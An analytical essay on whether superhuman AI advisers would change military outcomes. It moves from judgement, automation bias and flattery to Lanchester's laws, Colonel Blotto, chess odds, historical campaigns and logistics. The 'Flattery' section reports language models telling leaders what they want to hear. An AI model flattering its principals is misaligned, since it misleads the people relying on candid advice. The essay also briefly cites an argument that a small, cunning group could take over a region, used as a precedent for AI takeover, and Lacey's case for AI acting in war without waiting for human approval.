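Leaders who accept the same prediction can still make different decisions, because they must also judge how bad each outcome would be. An adviser might put the chance of an attack on an embassy at 10%. A minister who thinks an attack with the staff inside would be twenty times as bad as a needless evacuation would evacuate, because the risk is above 5%. Another, who thinks it would be five times as bad, would leave the staff there unless the risk passed 20%.

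Better prediction can make judgement less important in a particular case. If a better adviser could show that an attack was almost certain, or almost impossible, both ministers would give the same order despite their difference in judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion is therefore more convincing where forecasts stay uncertain, as they usually do in war, and where readily available predictions give leaders many more choices to make.

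In a December 2026 essay in Military Strategy Magazine, M.L.R. Smith similarly distinguishes intelligence from judgement. Intelligence here includes acquiring and organising information and reasoning from it. As machines make intelligence abundant, the ability to produce a sophisticated assessment may no longer distinguish a strategist from anyone else with a good model, and judgement becomes more important. Smith leaves open whether AI can only assist with judgement or might eventually exercise it.

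A machine might learn judgement from examples. An adviser that had seen a president decide hundreds of questions like the one about the embassy could estimate how the president weighs lives against embarrassment, and apply those weights more consistently than the president does. This would work best for decisions that recur, and presidents have rarely had to choose whether to risk a nuclear war. A machine that copied past choices would also repeat the president's mistakes and miss any change in the president's priorities.

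Lindsay's deeper objection, taken from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers "don't give a damn". They can't make moral or institutional commitments, and they have nothing to lose in a war that people fight and die in. Experiments could show whether a machine predicts a leader's choices well, but not whether it has any right to make them. A government might reasonably refuse to delegate those choices even to a machine that makes them very well.

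### Trusting machines too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The automated tracking and identification systems failed, and the operators' established practice was to accept the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, in a study discussed below, describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

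Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to produce the most trust in it, but switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right.

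In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used the same test to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In easy rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

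Kahn and colleagues report much higher rates of algorithm aversion, about 45% in both groups. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts everyone who received right advice and did not switch. Judging by the number of rounds, this seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The cadets had been right 77% of the time in practice, so many of them had no reason to switch.

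These experiments provide little evidence about presidents and chiefs of staff. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the American military as a whole. Recognising a tail fin also differs from choosing a war aim, because the participants could compare the aircraft with a guide. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the true effect of generative AI on military staffs' decision-making "unexplored".

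A better adviser may make automation bias worse, because few people closely examine a recommendation that follows a hundred sound ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The law professor Thomas A. Smith argues that following advice reliably better than one's own decisions is often rational, but that doing so throughout a career may erode the ability to notice when the advice is wrong (summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026). This gets worse if institutions demand an explanation only from people who depart from the recommendation. A general who loses can point to the procedure if they followed the machine, but faces an inquiry if they overruled it. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood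 as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, writes that headquarters now have a greater shortage of people willing to say no than of time. Guthrie, writing for an Australian Army website, fears that staffs will become validators rather than thinkers.

### Flattery

Language models can flatter a leader as Golikov did, but they do so because developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering. In the business newsletter *Move 37 in the Boardroom*, Liberty (2026) predicts that an executive who asks in the right way will get a polished memo explaining why a terrible acquisition is visionary. This is an opinion rather than an experimental finding, and evidence about flattery in ordinary chatbots may not apply to an adviser that a government has trained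 and tested for candour.

Even moderate flattery makes approval much less informative. If a leader's favourite plan is as likely to be good as bad, and an honest adviser assesses such plans correctly 80% of the time, its approval raises the chance that the plan is good from 50% to 80%. If the adviser gives its honest assessment only half the time and otherwise agrees with the leader, it approves 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, so its approval raises the chance only to 60%. Its objections are as informative as before, because 80% of them still concern bad plans. A leader with a flattering adviser should therefore take its objections very seriously, the opposite of what Stalin did. Asking for the best case against each option without revealing a favourite would also help.

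An adviser that doesn't flatter has to persuade, and Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with that. They compare it to talking a dog into giving up a bone. A leader, unlike a dog, can follow an argument, so a clearer explanation may work. But a leader who would have invaded the Soviet Union despite knowing about its tanks may be nearly as hard to persuade as the dog.

### If war moves too fast for leaders

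James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects that commanders will soon have no time to consider advice. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he argues that AI will control the decisive early battles of future wars, and that an army that makes its systems wait for human approval, or slows them down so that people can intervene, will lose to one that does not. He points to the American campaign against Iran in 2026, in which Maven and the language model Claude helped plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. He also repeats a report that Israeli commanders in Gaza had 20 seconds to decide on a target, but Kahn and colleagues say that early reporting of this kind was probably incorrect.

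In Lacey's scenario, people still decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. They also write the commander's intent, a statement of aims and limits that might run to tens of thousands of pages. Once the fighting starts, AI agents interpret it without further orders. Because officers will have to do their thinking beforehand, Lacey wants them to understand war more deeply than any earlier generation did.

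Good advice would be harder to recognise in a document of 20,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one officer would need about 670 hours to read it. Nearly 200 million pairs of pages might contradict each other, and Parnas's objection about testing would apply to the whole document. AI could search for contradictions, but it could not settle which of two conflicting aims the president should give up.

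Lacey's agents would also make decisions that are plainly political. If losses in the Taiwan Strait were heavy, they might abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere, which could mean abandoning Taiwan. Cyberattacks may unfold in milliseconds, but a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs about 40 minutes to cross the strait at its narrowest point. That is too little time for anyone to direct thousands of drones individually, but enough for an adviser to ask a president whether to keep fighting for the strait.

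Lacey accepts that the opening exchange may not settle the war. The losing side may refuse to give up, and both sides may run out of drones and missiles first. Soldiers would then have to take and hold ground, and leaders would again have days or weeks to decide.

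## How far skill can make up for smaller forces

Once a leader accepts a plan, troops have to carry it out, often against a larger enemy force. In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how quickly two opposing forces destroy each other. They give a rough idea of how much better a smaller force has to be to win, and how much a clever plan can change that.

### Lanchester's two laws

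Suppose 100 Green soldiers meet 300 Reds on open ground, where everyone can see and shoot at everyone else. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If each Red puts r Greens out of action per hour, and each Green puts g Reds out of action, then:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the battle, rR² − gG². Under this "square law", Red wins if the quantity is positive and Green wins if it is negative. If 300 Reds fight 100 equally good Greens, Red kills all the Greens and has about 283 men left (the square root of 300² − 100²), a loss of only about 17. To break even, each Green would have to be nine times as effective as each Red.

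Lanchester's linear law applies when the larger side can't use all its numbers at once. In a narrow pass, swordsmen fight one against one while the rest wait their turn. The same law describes artillery firing blindly into an area, because a bigger force has more guns but also gives the enemy more to hit. The constant quantity is now rR − gG, so Greens who are outnumbered three to one need to be three times as effective to match the Reds.

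The smaller side can also do better under the square law by fighting parts of the enemy in turn. If Red's force is split into N equal groups and Green fights them one after another, Red's fighting strength falls from rR² to rR²/N. For example, 100 Greens beat 300 equally good Reds split into ten groups of 30, and have about 32 men left.

| How 100 Greens meet 300 Reds | Effectiveness each Green needs to break even |
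|---|---|
| Square law, all the Reds together | 9 times a Red's |
| Square law, three groups in turn | 3 times |
| Square law, nine groups in turn | The same as a Red's |
| Linear law | 3 times |

In principle, planning can therefore achieve what would otherwise take soldiers nine times as good. But this only works if Red's groups stay apart long enough for Green to beat each one, and Red's commander will try to bring them together.

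In February 1814, Napoleon led about 30,000 men against a Prussian and Russian army of more than 50,000 that was strung out along the roads to Paris, and won four battles in five days. The allies lost several times as many men as he did. But they regrouped, brought up more troops and took Paris at the end of March, and Napoleon abdicated in April.

### How well the laws fit

A close fit to a single battle does little to show whether the square law or the linear law is right. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a study of American troop strength on the Pacific island of Iwo Jima in 1945, in which the square law explained 99% of the variation and the linear law explained 90%. The basic laws fail for the 1943 tank battle at Kursk.

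MacKay thinks this is to be expected, because nobody keeps good daily records during a constant, tactically blind slaughter, and the good records that exist usually cover a series of smaller fights. Researchers have also tried estimating the exponent on numbers from the data. This exponent is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. The estimates differ greatly between battles, and MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

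MacKay cites an analysis of many battles that implies an exponent of about 0.7. If that is right, a side outnumbered three to one needs only about 2.2 times its opponent's effectiveness per soldier. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* also reports that attackers' casualties in historical battles rise with the number of attackers, whereas in Lanchester's model a larger attacking force should win faster and lose fewer men.

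Numbers therefore seem to matter less in real battles than the square law implies. One likely reason is that commanders already avoid the kind of open fighting it describes. If so, human staffs already achieve part of the gain that the equations show is possible through clever planning.

### Dividing forces among fronts

In the game Colonel Blotto, which the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921, two commanders secretly divide their forces among several fronts, and whoever sends more to a front wins it. The commanders' only decision is where to send troops, so the game isolates one thing an adviser could help with.

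In 2006 the economist Brian Roberson calculated what share of the fronts each side can expect to win when their forces are unequal and both play perfectly. If the fronts are equally valuable and the weaker side has a fraction b of the stronger side's forces, the weaker side wins b/2 of the fronts on average. A side with half its opponent's forces can therefore expect to win a quarter of the fronts, and a side with a third can expect to win a sixth.

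An example with ten fronts shows why. The stronger side has 100 brigades and the weaker side has 50. The stronger side sends a random number between 0 and 20 to each front, with the numbers always adding up to 100. The weaker side's chance of winning a front is then proportional to the number of brigades it sends there, up to 20. If it spreads its brigades evenly, it has a 25% chance on each of the ten fronts. If it sends ten brigades to each of five fronts, it has a 50% chance on each of those. Either way, it wins an average of 2.5 fronts.

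The result holds only when b ≥ 2/n, where n is the number of fronts (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026, *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*). A side with half its opponent's forces therefore needs at least four fronts. With three, its share is two-ninths, or 22%, by the formula for smaller values of b in Roberson's *Errata* (2010). With two, a side with less than half its opponent's forces wins nothing, because the stronger side can outnumber it on both.

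Skill matters more when the opponent plays badly. If the stronger side always sends ten brigades to each front, the weaker side can send eleven to each of four and win all four. Information can help even more. A weaker side that saw the stronger side's random deployment beforehand could attack the thinly held fronts, and would typically win about six of the ten. But not every kind of information is enough to make up for smaller forces. In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019), only the weaker side knows how much each front is worth, yet with four fronts, a side with less than half the forces still can't expect to come out ahead.

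Blotto also assumes that troops have no other use, so the stronger side always commits everything. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) drops that assumption. Suppose a state with 100 brigades faces one with 25 over ten fronts, and each state values the ten fronts together as much as 200 brigades used elsewhere. By the paper's formula, the stronger state commits only 50 brigades, and the weaker one's expected share of the fronts doubles from 12.5% to 25%. A weak state may therefore gain more from choosing a dispute its rival cares little about than from deploying its troops brilliantly.

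### Chess with a piece missing

In chess, we can measure directly how much material superior play is worth, because an engine can start without some of its pieces. Developers have adapted versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that runs on home computers, for this purpose. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost 14–2 in fast games when the engine began without a knight, and 9.5–4.5 when it began without a rook.

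In a later challenge, the engine played without its queen and its opponent played without one knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 fast games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20–14.

These handicaps are smaller than they sound. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), each side starts with 39 points of material, excluding the king. The engine had 92% of its opponent's material when it played without a knight, 87% without a rook and 83% in the queen-for-knight games. Kaufman thinks the usual values suit endgames better than opening positions, but on any reasonable count the engine was far from outnumbered three to one.

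The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that creating and keeping tension matters much more to the engine's success in these games than always playing the best move in the usual sense, and that the engine often accepts a still worse position to get chances. It also avoids even exchanges because, as Kaufman points out, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. A smaller army has a similar reason to avoid trading losses one for one.

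The handicap matters much more when people have time to think. At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, players with an extra rook had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for the engine, 8 draws and 5 losses. The players' average rating was 2166, well below master level. The engine's performance without a rook was about 600 rating points lower than in fast games against top grandmasters. A player rated 600 points below an opponent would be expected to score roughly 3%.

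Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player would need a rating of about 2400 to make an even match with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight. The best players are rated above 2800, so they should win with an extra knight. Kaufman (2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, suggests that even ten minutes each plus five seconds a move is enough to give Nakamura a balanced match at knight odds. Strategic decisions usually allow hours or weeks, so slow games are the better guide to them.

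Even this exchange rate may not carry over to war:

- Each chess player moves one piece at a time, so the player with more pieces can't use them all at once. A larger army can attack in several places on the same day.
- A chess player can win with a smaller force by trapping one piece, the king. Few states collapse when they lose a single person or city, though Pizarro found one that nearly did.
- Neither player can run out of fuel or lose a sound plan to fog or a broken bridge, as a commander can in war.
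- Nakamura had no engine to help him. With a good engine choosing his moves, an extra knight would almost certainly have been enough to win.

A superhuman player can make up for a missing knight only because its opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat the engine scored at least 97% for accuracy on a standard computer check. This reliance on mistakes matters most when both states have AI advisers, because a larger army with its own competent adviser would be much harder to trick.

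### How armies use their forces

The political scientist Stephen Biddle studied real battles in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that since about 1900, firepower has been so deadly that results depend mainly on whether armies know how to survive it. Attackers have to spread out, use cover and fire at the enemy to keep them under cover while small groups advance. Defenders need positions many kilometres deep, with reserves behind them. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. In his account, an army that has mastered them suffers much less from an enemy's superior numbers and technology than one that hasn't.

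He tests this on battles where counting troops and weapons predicts the wrong outcome. In March 1918, German infantry using these methods broke through a British army that had put too many of its men near the front, and advanced up to 40 miles in two weeks. In July 1944, British armoured divisions attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans and support from about 2,000 bombers. The German defence was deep and had reserves, and British tanks often advanced without enough infantry. The British gained about seven miles and lost several hundred tanks.

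Biddle also examined a tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War in which American troops destroyed a much larger Iraqi force with hardly any losses. He and his colleagues refought the battle in a computer simulation and corrected the Iraqis' mistakes, for example by having them dig in their tanks properly. American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their better technology.

If Biddle is right, using forces well makes a large difference. It is less clear that a superhuman adviser would help armies do so, since they have had manuals on these methods since the First World War. Biddle argues that many armies fail to use the methods because they require well-trained junior officers who can act on their own, and some governments are afraid to have such officers. An adviser could quickly explain this to such a government, but retraining the army would take years.

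The American colonel and historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure differences in quality between armies. His model predicted the result of a battle from numbers, weapons, terrain and posture. If an army did better than predicted, he attributed the difference to its combat effectiveness. In several dozen engagements in 1943 and 1944, he found that 100 German troops were about as effective as 120 British or American troops. He estimated that Israeli troops were about twice as effective as Egyptian troops in 1973.

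The historian John Sloan Brown objected in 1986 that Dupuy's sample included too many of Germany's best divisions. Dupuy's figure also reflects everything his model left out, including training, morale, luck and errors in the data, so generalship is only part of it. Even with all of this included, his estimates are far below the ninefold advantage in effectiveness that a side outnumbered three to one would need under the square law, and mostly below the threefold advantage it would need under the linear law. Good staff work and good soldiers together seem to be worth perhaps a fifth more troops against another well-run army, and twice as many or more against a badly run one.

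### Power on paper and the results of conflicts

Material strength alone does not seem to decide who wins military disputes. Political scientists usually measure it by combining a country's population, urban population, military spending, troops, energy use, and iron and steel output. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, 2019) found that the ratio between two countries' scores was barely better than guessing at predicting how their disputes ended.

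Carroll and Kenkel then gave the same raw data to machine-learning models, which improved on guessing about ten times as much as the ratio did. Much of the ratio's failure therefore came from how researchers had combined the numbers, and it doesn't show that skill and luck settle most disputes. The new models still left most of the uncertainty unexplained, but that remainder includes the effects of distance, allies, resolve and how much each side cared, as well as strategy, so it can't be used to estimate how much difference better advice would make.

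Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong on a measure combining armed forces and population. The weaker side won about 29% of them. Its share of wins rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft divides strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, such as guerrilla war, which target the enemy's will to fight. The weak side won 24% of the time when both sides used the same approach and 63% when they used opposite approaches. It won 29% of the time overall, so the approaches must have matched in nearly nine conflicts out of ten. If the choice of approach caused the whole difference, a weak state that always chose the opposite approach would raise its chances from 29% to 63%, while a strong state that always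 matched its enemy's approach would reduce the weak side's chances only to 24%.

This is some of the best evidence that choosing a better strategy can make up for a very large difference in strength. It probably overstates the effect, because weak sides can choose guerrilla war more easily when they have mountains, a friendly border and a population willing to hide them. Strong sides also often lost because they had less at stake and gave up. A government doesn't need superhuman advice to think of guerrilla war, though it may need help deciding whether it can survive one.

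### What one general adds

The effect of individual commanders is hard to measure because armies tend to give good generals good troops. *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it* (2017), by the data analyst Ethan Arsht, uses Wikipedia data on thousands of battles to estimate roughly how often an average general with the same troop numbers would have won. Napoleon commanded in 43 of the battles and won nearly 17 more than an average general would have. Julius Caesar came second, with about seven extra wins in 17 battles. Robert E. Lee did slightly worse than average.

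These estimates adjust for the number of troops but not their quality, and Wikipedia's figures for ancient armies are often barely more reliable than legend. Some of Napoleon's extra wins were due to the French army and his marshals. But two extra wins in every five battles is a big effect, and even half of that would be valuable.

This gain probably also shrinks as opponents learn. In 1813, Napoleon's enemies agreed to retreat when he was present and attack his marshals instead. They beat several marshals that summer and autumn, then combined their armies and defeated Napoleon himself at Leipzig.

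### Cortés and Pizarro

Writers on AI often cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which small forces defeated much larger ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the conquistadors to illustrate a technological lead. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues instead that a modest lead in technology, combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning, can be enough for a small group to take over a region.

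Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. But when he besieged the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and, by common estimates, at least 75,000 allied warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. The allies made up about 99% of the besieging force, and they also carried the supplies and knew the country.

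Smallpox also helped Cortés. It reached Tenochtitlan in autumn 1520, killed the new emperor and a large part of the population, and weakened the city before the siege. It killed many of Cortés's allies too, which let him influence who succeeded some of their rulers.

Steel swords, armour and horses gave each Spaniard a big advantage in close combat, but weapons alone were not enough. In the summer of 1520, before the epidemic, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of Spaniards as they fled along the causeways, where horses were little use. Cortés survived because Tlaxcala took him back. He then had thirteen small warships built to control the lake around the city, so that he could return without depending on the causeways.

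Cortés was most skilled at gaining and keeping allies. Through his interpreter Malintzin, he learned which cities resented the Aztecs. But the Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades, and their leaders had their own reasons for using Cortés. A superhuman adviser might be very good at finding such grievances, but it could not have created them.

Francisco Pizarro's victory depended more on a single ambush. In November 1532, he had 168 men at Cajamarca, in northern Peru, near an Inca army of perhaps 80,000. The emperor Atahualpa accepted an invitation to meet and came into the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them without serious weapons. Pizarro had hidden his horsemen and guns in the buildings around the square. The Spaniards seized Atahualpa and killed thousands of people without losing a man, and the army outside did not attack while Pizarro held the emperor.

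In Lanchester's terms, Pizarro never fought the 80,000. He could succeed because Atahualpa badly misjudged him and because the Inca empire depended on orders from one man. The empire had just been through a civil war, which may have started because an epidemic killed the previous emperor. Many of its subject peoples also joined the Spaniards. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor Moctezuma in 1519, but Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. A state whose opponent has a superhuman adviser could be in Atahualpa's position if it doesn't understand what kind of move is possible.

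The Incas learned to fight the Spanish more effectively within a few years. In 1536, one of their generals, Quizo Yupanqui, trapped Spanish columns in narrow mountain passes and destroyed them by rolling boulders from above. When he attacked Lima, on flat ground, Spanish cavalry killed him and broke up his army. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. Pizarro had captured the emperor by surprise in an afternoon, but completing the conquest took forty years, many more Spaniards and many local allies.

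### Well-prepared defences

Modern states are harder to surprise, and their armies expect attack. Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". He argues that an attacker who masses troops in one place exposes them to destruction, while defenders can disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AI that could simulate the battlefield might find the route through with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose a great deal.

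Ukraine's offensive in summer 2023 suggests that skill can do only so much against prepared defenses. Ukrainian troops had Western tanks and training, and hoped to reach the Sea of Azov. They met minefields and trenches that Russia had spent months preparing, and advanced only about ten miles on the main axis. A better plan might have concentrated more force in one place or started earlier, but probably no plan would have let them cross the minefields without heavy losses.

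Skilled attackers have sometimes broken strong defences, though. In June 1916, the Russian general Alexei Brusilov attacked Austro-Hungarian lines that had taken months to build, with only a modest advantage in numbers. He struck at many points along a front of about 300 miles, so the defenders could not tell where to send their reserves. His troops dug trenches close to the enemy's before the attack and used short, accurate bombardments instead of long ones that gave warning. They took about 200,000 prisoners in the first two weeks. German reinforcements then arrived, and Russia lost hundreds of thousands of men that summer in later attacks that gained much less.

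In October 1973, Egyptian troops had to cross the Suez Canal and breach a sand rampart up to 20 metres high. Israeli planners expected this to take a day or more, long enough for their reserves to arrive. An Egyptian engineer, Baki Zaki Yousef, had suggested washing the sand away with high-pressure water pumps, and the troops used them to open gaps in a few hours. Fewer than 300 Egyptians died on the first day, although their commanders had feared thousands of deaths.

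Egypt's breach of the Israeli defences along the canal comes close to getting past a defence by reasoning alone, since it needed only one good idea and some commercial pumps. But only about 450 Israelis held the forts there, and tens of thousands of Egyptians crossed on the first day. The pumps let Egypt use its advantage in numbers before Israel could mobilise.

In both cases, the defenders had prepared for the wrong attack. An adviser that considers thousands of unusual plans could help an attacker find one the defenders haven't prepared for, but the defender's adviser could also search for ways through the rampart. Brusilov and the Egyptians also had to hide their preparations, which would be much harder under constant watch by drones and satellites. Weisiger expects well-supplied defences that use advanced AI to become even harder to break.

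## Supply, production and time, and whether invention can loosen them

An army can keep attacking, or hold a strong defence, only while food, fuel and ammunition reach it every day. In autumn 1944, an American division in Europe and its share of the supporting troops needed about 650 tons a day, according to *The Tyranny of Logistics*, part of the US Army's official history. How much arrives depends on the trucks and the distance. If N trucks each carry c tons and cover v miles a day, and each trip includes h days of loading and unloading, the daily delivery to a front d miles away is:

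Nc / (2d/v + h)

Suppose an army has 5,000 trucks that each carry five tons and cover 150 miles a day. Loading and unloading take a day per round trip. At 75 miles from the port, a round trip takes two days, and the trucks deliver 12,500 tons a day, enough for 19 divisions. At 225 miles they can supply nine divisions, and at 450 miles only five. On the longest trip, a truck that does six miles to the gallon burns about half a ton of petrol, nearly a tenth of its load.

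An advance outruns its supply lines when deliveries fall below what the troops use. With these trucks, sixteen divisions reach that point about 105 miles from the port. A planner who halved the loading time would extend that distance to about 143 miles, which might be enough to win a campaign. At 450 miles, though, halving the loading time would raise deliveries by only 8%, because the trucks spend nearly all their time on the road.

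### The Allied advance of autumn 1944

After breaking out of Normandy at the end of July 1944, the Allies chased the Germans across France far faster than planned. The historian Roland Ruppenthal calculates in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy* that between 25 August and 12 September they covered ground for which the plan had allowed 260 days. They reached a line that planners had not expected them to reach until May 1945. American supplies still came ashore only at Cherbourg and the invasion beaches, up to 450 miles behind the front, and the US First and Third Armies were receiving about half of what they needed.

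Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the armies in the north, wanted to concentrate on a single thrust to Berlin. Eisenhower's supply staff worked out what that would take:

| | Truck companies, or their equivalent |
|---|---|
| Needed for the thrust | 489 |
| Available | 347 |
| Shortfall | 142 |
| Gain from flying in 2,000 tons a day | 60 |
| Gain from taking other divisions' trucks | 181 |

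On paper, the aircraft and borrowed trucks more than covered the shortfall. But ten American divisions would have had to stay where they were, without transport, and another twelve would have remained inactive. Only three American divisions could have gone as far as Berlin, on reduced supplies. The staff had also assumed that by 15 September the Allies would be on the Rhine and unloading 1,500 tons a day at Antwerp, but neither had happened by then.

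A perfect planner could have improved on what the Allies did, above all at Antwerp. British troops captured the port on 4 September with its docks nearly intact, but German troops still held the banks of the long estuary that ships had to use. The Allied naval commander, Admiral Bertram Ramsay, had warned the day before that the Germans could easily block the port. Montgomery instead gave priority to an airborne attack in the Netherlands, and the first convoy did not unload at Antwerp until 28 November. Clearing the estuary first might have saved several weeks. But Ramsay had already seen the problem, so the Allies needed commanders who would act on his advice more than they needed a cleverer adviser.

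The Brittany ports are a less clear case. In early August, Eisenhower let most of General George Patton's Third Army turn east instead of capturing them, although the plan had counted on them for nearly 14,000 tons a day. In *A Marine Corps Logistician Examines Logistics Planning and Execution During Operation OVERLORD*, Patrick Williams names this decision as one reason the advance stopped at the German frontier. But the drive east helped destroy a German army, and the front was soon 400 to 500 miles from Brittany. By the truck formula, ports that far back would have helped little.

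Better scheduling would also have helped. The Allies took so many trucks from the docks to supply the front that only sixteen companies were left to clear the ports, and more than a hundred ships waited offshore to unload. A computer could probably have divided the trucks better between the docks and the front, but it could not have produced another 142 truck companies that month.

Before the invasion, staff officers had predicted a shortage of trucks even for the slow advance they expected. A planner who had known in 1943 how fast the pursuit would be could have ordered more trucks and trained more drivers. By September 1944, when the speed was clear, it was too late. Supply planning is therefore most useful long before a campaign, when forecasts of the campaign are least accurate.

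### When more planning adds nothing

Suppose that each offensive needs one plan and 100,000 tons of supplies. The number of offensives is then the smaller of two quantities:

offensives = min(plans, tons / 100,000)

If each offensive needs one plan and 100,000 tons of supplies, a staff with 300,000 tons can launch three, whether it has ten plans or an adviser that writes ten thousand. This rule assumes that plans and supplies are needed in fixed proportions, so more planning adds nothing once supplies are short.

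Few real tasks are that rigid. The adviser can pick the best three of its ten thousand plans, and one of them may need only half the usual supplies. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use a more flexible rule for the whole economy. Physical work P lets people affect the world, and intelligence I lets them do it well. In a simple version that gives the two equal weight, output is:

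Y = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is zero when the proportions are fixed and rises as substitution gets easier. If physical work stays at 1 while intelligence grows, output is as follows:

| Intelligence | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
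| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

No amount of intelligence can more than double output when σ is 0.5, but there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher. Kording and Marinescu think that σ is below 1 and that the returns to intelligence therefore level off. But they take their figure from research on how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines, which may be a poor guide to war.

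Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russia show that planning can partly replace materiel. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises research by RUSI, a British defence institute. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones against a well-defended site, about ten usually get through. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so each one that arrives costs Ukraine $200,000 to $1.2 million. Ukraine therefore looks for undefended sites, and for places where flammable material lets a few drones do a lot of damage. If three-quarters of the drones got through at an undefended site, Ukraine would need to send only thirteen for about ten to arrive.

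An adviser could search for such targets better than a human staff, but Russia can also move its defences. According to RUSI, Ukraine has sometimes outmanoeuvred Russian air defences with complex attacks but has rarely been able to repeat them.

### Ukraine's drone war

In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of just one type, the small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Estimates for 2026 vary, partly because they don't all count the same things. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn expected five to six million drones and other uncrewed systems. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gives six to seven million for FPV drones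 alone. President Zelensky claimed ten million a year for all drones and set a target of twenty million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

Both sides lose drones almost as fast as they make them. Ukrainian forces shot down a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August 2026, or one a day for every 1.5 kilometres of front (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*). *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Charles Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. Horowitz and colleagues put Ukraine's production that year at about four million drones, or roughly five for each successful strike. Some of those drones were for reconnaissance or training, but many must have crashed, lost their signal or missed.

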